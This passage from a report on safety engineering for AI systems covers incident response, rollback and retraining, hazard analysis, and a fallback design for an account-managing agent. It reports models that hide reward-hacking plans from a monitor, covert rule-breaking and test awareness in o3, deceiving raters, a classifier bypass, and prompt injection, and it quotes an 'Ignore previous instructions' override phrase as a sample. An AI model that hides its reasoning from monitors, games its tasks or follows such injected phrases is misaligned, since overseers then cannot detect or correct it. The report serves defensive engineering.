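Choi and colleagues do not claim that the copied habits caused the changes in score, since a summary also removes useful facts. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that changing models for only the last turn of a conversation shifted results significantly, sometimes for the better. A developer therefore has to test the particular pair of models in both directions.

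### AIR: stopping an agent and writing a new rule

GuardedAct tests a repair before running it, while AIR (Agent Incident Response) deals with an agent that has already done something harmful. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes rules with three parts: a tool whose use triggers the rule, a condition to check, and a remedy. For example, one rule checks whether a sensitive file is now in an unprotected folder whenever the agent runs code. If so, the agent must delete the copy and look for others.

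AIR then ends the agent's original task and has the agent write a new guardrail rule, which blocks similar plans in the future. The whole process can run without a person.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5, and judged by hand whether it had worked. The table shows their combined results for each category.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | New rule prevented a repeat |
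|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 that could be undone | 535 |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

These are high success rates, but AIR checks for an incident only after the agent has acted. In the coding tests, 445 of the 567 incidents (78%) were of irreversible types, such as posting a sensitive file online, so AIR could only try to prevent them from happening again.

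AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, but with so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5%. Of the 35 harmless browser tasks, 27 failed for other reasons, which may have left AIR less to check. None of the 85 were coding tasks. The checks made the agents take about 1.4 times as long on harmless tasks.

The new rules can also have side effects. The incident rule above concerned *sensitive* files in an unprotected folder, but the paper's example guardrail rule blocks any plan to copy files from system folders into users' folders. It would also stop an agent from copying a harmless settings template. If an agent adds a slightly too broad rule after each incident, it may gradually become unable to do its job, even though each rule looks reasonable on its own. A simple precaution is to test every new rule on past harmless tasks before it takes effect.

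AIR also relies on the agent to judge its own actions. An agent that misunderstands what counts as sensitive may make a mistake and then fail to notice it, which is a common-cause failure. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a second checker.

There is less evidence on what happens to tasks that AIR ends early. Ending the task is sensible when an agent has just leaked a file, but riskier when the agent has moved money out of one account and not yet into another.

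Stopping an agent also takes time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI company supervises its own coding agents. They questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough. An agent that changes one file a minute would make 30 changes before anyone could react. They also found that the documents described an authority to pause or restrict AI agents but didn't say who held it.

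### Rollback and retraining

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollback took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

A rollback brings back the old version's faults and can also break products whose developers have rewritten their prompts for the newer version. These effects are hard to predict, but they are easy to test because the old version still exists. A company can keep the old version running for a small share of traffic and test the company's current prompts and tools on it every week.

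Retraining is harder to test because it produces a new model. A model's abilities and habits all depend on the same large set of numbers, so engineers can't change just one rule, as they could with Millard's freezer controller. They train the model on examples of better behaviour, which adjusts the numbers and may alter behaviour that none of the examples covered.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a newly trained classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase.

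Two experiments in 2025 found more worrying side effects, because they made the original fault harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to cheat. During training, they penalized it whenever a second model, used as a monitor, spotted such a plan. With enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing down its plans, so the monitor no longer caught it.

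Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they report that covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The retrained model also wrote more often that it was probably in a test, and they found in further experiments that this belief itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does real work.

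Testing only for the original fault would have made both retrained models look better than they were. Engineers also need to test behaviour they did not mean to change, and this takes large samples. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of harmless requests before retraining and 1.5% afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a team would need about 7,700 harmless requests for each version. Running that many tests is practical for a classifier, which only has to give a verdict, but much less so for an agent that takes an hour over each task.

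### What hazard analyses of AI systems have found

Several groups have tried STPA on AI systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to a system that predicts infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and a set of image generators. STPA's steps needed few changes. A recurring problem was missing feedback between teams, for example between the people who collected a dataset and those who later trained a model on it.

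Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used a language model to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. It listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2, and they merged these into 50. One was that the app might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions. They also treated upgrading or downgrading the model as a control action. The results were rather general, such as that a premature upgrade could destabilise operations, so a designer would still have to work out what might break.

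Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published arrangements for supervising coding agents. In one, the documents named somebody who could expand an AI system's use before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it, though companies may simply not publish such details. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that itself performs STPA, and found that two of the tool's outputs could come from different model versions without warning. After a rollback, that would make it hard to tell which version had caused a fault.

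Failure mode analysis has produced useful checklists. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) connects faults in data, models, tools and organisations to their causes, warning signs and controls. The method is less helpful when the fault is hard to observe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to deceive the people who rate its answers. The paper grades the severity of this failure as catastrophic, its likelihood as low but not zero, and the chance of detecting it as extremely low. Engineers can see from these grades that the risk is serious, but not which safeguards to build.

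These studies mainly show that the methods can be applied to AI, not how many accidents they would prevent. A worked example gives a better idea of what an analyst can find.

### A fallback for an agent that manages accounts

Suppose a company rents out washing machines and other appliances, and an AI agent manages its customers' accounts. A classifier looks for signs that an outsider is manipulating the agent, for instance with instructions hidden in an email. If it finds any, the software switches the conversation to a smaller, more narrowly trained model, passing it on in the same way as Anthropic's fallback.

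The losses to avoid are customers losing money or an appliance, the company losing money, and outsiders obtaining private data. The analyst lists four hazards: an account is half changed, the company has paid the same refund twice, the agent is following an outsider's instructions, and nobody is handling a request.

The control structure has four levels.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
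|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Fallback software | Set the classifier's sensitivity, turn the fallback off | Number of switches |
| Fallback software | Both models | Block, switch, switch back | Requests, answers and the classifier's verdicts |
| The active model | Account system | End or open a contract, pay a refund, book a delivery | Results recorded in the conversation |
| Account system | Payments and deliveries | Pay, dispatch | Confirmations |

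The fallback software receives no information about the account, so it can't detect whether the agent is answering a simple question or is halfway through a refund. The analyst can now ask when each command to switch would be unsafe.

| Control action | Unsafe when |
|---|---|
| Switching | The request is harmless and the smaller model can't complete it |
| Not switching | An outsider is controlling the agent |
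| Switching too late | The agent has already sent money or data to the outsider |
| Switching in mid-transaction | A command has run but is missing from the second model's history |
| Staying switched for too long | Later requests need the stronger model |
| Switching back too soon | The suspicious text is still in the conversation |

The fourth row is the least obvious, so the analyst looks for a way it could happen. A customer is exchanging a small washing machine for a large one and is owed a $400 deposit:

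1. The main model writes a reply containing two commands, one to refund $400 and one to book the delivery. The company's program runs each command as soon as it arrives.
2. The delivery command includes a note from the customer's file: "Ignore previous instructions and use the back door." The classifier mistakes this for an attack and cuts off the reply.
3. The smaller model takes over. It receives the earlier conversation and any ordinary text in the interrupted reply, but not the refund command.
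4. According to its history, the customer is still owed $400, so it pays the refund again.

Apart from the classifier's false alarm, every part works as designed. The second model has a wrong process model, like the Millard controller, which had no record of the hot gas in the coils. Anthropic's guide instructs developers to remove such commands from the history and discard partial output after a refusal, but neither step reverses a payment already made.

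The simplest remedy is for the program to wait until a reply is complete before it runs any command. This prevents the double refund, but an account can still end up half changed if the switch happens between two replies. Suppose the main model has ended the old contract and is about to open the new one when the switch happens. The smaller model can see the first step, but it may not be able to read the main model's private reasoning, which contains the rest of the plan. If the smaller model is overloaded, neither model opens the new contract.

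A more reliable remedy is to give each step of a task a fixed number and have the account system reject any number it has already processed. The company's program has to assign the numbers, because a second model would probably give the same step a new number. The account system should also keep a list of unfinished exchanges and alert a person if one stays open for more than a few minutes.

If the alarm is false, the software should let the agent finish the exchange before switching, but if an outsider really is in control, finishing could send the money to a thief. The designer can avoid this conflict by freezing payments at the switch, then having the second model read the account's actual state before it does anything else.

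### Is the fallback worth having?

Applying the formula from the Millstone case requires some assumptions, which are invented except where stated. The agent handles a million tasks a year. An outsider tries to manipulate it in 100 of them (D), and the classifier misses 5% of these attempts (p). Each attempt the classifier stops would have cost $2,000 (A). The classifier also raises 10,000 false alarms a year (S).

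Each switch has two costs. The smaller model fails in an extra 10% of tasks, which is about the difference that Ganz and colleagues found between a strong Claude model working alone and a weaker one finishing its work. Each failure costs $25 in staff time, or an average of $2.50 per switch. In addition, a quarter of switches happen in mid-transaction, and without any protection 30% of those leave an error that costs $300. This adds 0.25 × 0.30 × 300 = $22.50, so the harm per switch is $25. The same figure serves for a false alarm (F) and for the side effects of a real one (H). The net benefit is

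100 × 0.95 × 2,000 − 100 × 0.95 × 25 − 10,000 × 25 = −$62,375 a year.

If numbered steps and the other protections reduce mid-transaction errors from 30% to 1%, the harm per switch falls to $3.25. A third option is to have a person take over every flagged task, at $8 per task.

| What happens after an alarm | 10,000 false alarms a year | 1,500 false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback without protection | −$62,000 | +$150,000 |
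| Fallback with protection | +$157,000 | +$185,000 |
| A person takes over | +$109,000 | +$177,000 |

The second column assumes that the company can cut false alarms by 85%, as Anthropic reported for its biology fallbacks. Protecting the transactions is worth slightly more than this improvement in the classifier and is probably easier. With the better classifier, the protected fallback saves only about $8,000 a year compared with a person, which might not cover the cost of building and testing it.

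*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites Leveson's argument that probability is unknowable, which is a serious objection to this kind of calculation. As in the reactor example, the least certain number is how often the correction is needed, in this case because attackers change their methods. With 10,000 false alarms, the protected fallback does more good than harm only if there are more than about 17 attacks a year. The company can judge whether that many are plausible without estimating an exact number.

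The formula also counts only costs to the company and its customers, but Anthropic's classifiers protect people who have no connection with the user. A company that builds on a model with these classifiers can't turn off the blocking, so it can only decide what happens after a block.

### Tests and limits before deployment

The unsafe control actions can be turned into tests. The first test is to interrupt the exchange at every possible point, as an analyst could have done with Millard's defrost cycle. With three commands, a switch can come at seven points: before the first command, during each one, between consecutive commands, and after the last. The tester then checks the account itself instead of relying on the agent's report of what it did.

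A model can respond differently each time, so one successful run at each point is weak evidence that it is reliable there. If 300 runs at one point produce no errors, the true error rate there is probably below 1%, the figure assumed above. Testing seven points this way takes 2,100 runs, which is reasonable for software that can run on a copy of the account system. The company should repeat the tests whenever either model changes.

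Several other tests follow from the way real fallbacks work:

- **Missing fallbacks.** Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that features such as a retry button often build their own requests and can leave the fallback out. The tester should trigger a block from every such feature.
- **Several agents.** Only the agent that receives the refusal switches models. A test should check that the others don't repeat or undo its work.
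- **Text from elsewhere.** Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that files and search results can trigger a switch as well as the user's own words. The tests should therefore include real customer notes, with private details removed.
- **Overload.** The tester should make the second model unavailable and confirm that unfinished exchanges reach a person.

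The company also needs alert thresholds for problems that the tests miss. With 10,000 false alarms a year, it should expect just over one an hour on average. Ten in an hour would rarely happen by chance, even at a busy time, so the software should alert staff at that point. The cause might be a new phrase in the company's own emails that sets off the classifier. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and successful fallbacks separately and raising an alarm when the two numbers diverge.

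Capping the refunds the smaller model can pay would limit the cost of each mistake. The software should also avoid switching back mid-task, since in both experiments on model switching, a strong model did worse after inheriting a weaker one's history. For the next task, it can start the main model with the account's current state and a short summary.

### Can engineers analyse a part they cannot predict?

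A sceptic could object that these methods come from industries where the parts obey known laws. Engineers could calculate what Chernobyl's rods would do to the reactor, but nobody has equations that predict what a language model will write. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers choose a model's structure and training data but don't control what it learns, which makes the model hard to analyse as a system. Choi and colleagues found that the same model behaved differently depending on whose history it had read, which makes its behaviour even harder to predict.

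The objection holds for the model's internals. Listing "gives a wrong answer" as a failure mode in an FMEA adds little, and any probability attached to it may be out of date after the model's next update.

But the refund analysis needed only a list of the commands a model could send, what each would do to an account, and what information survived a switch. Ordinary software determines all of these, so the analysis didn't have to predict what either model would write. An analyst can assume that the model may send any permitted command at any time, just as Pakonen and colleagues let a controller's inputs vary freely when they check nuclear software. If the account system still rejects repeated refunds, the protection doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning the results of STPA into enforceable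 rules of this kind, which restrict where an agent can send data and in what order it can use its tools.

This reply works best when an agent has a few well-defined tools. It is weaker when the words themselves cause the harm, as with bad medical advice, because the text reaches the reader without passing through an account system. It is weaker still for the coding agents that Carlucci and colleagues studied, which may be able to change the code of the systems that monitor them. If they can, the surrounding control loop isn't fixed either. An engineer can restore some certainty by keeping the monitor, the off switch and the agent's permissions where the agent can't change them, and by testing that it can't.
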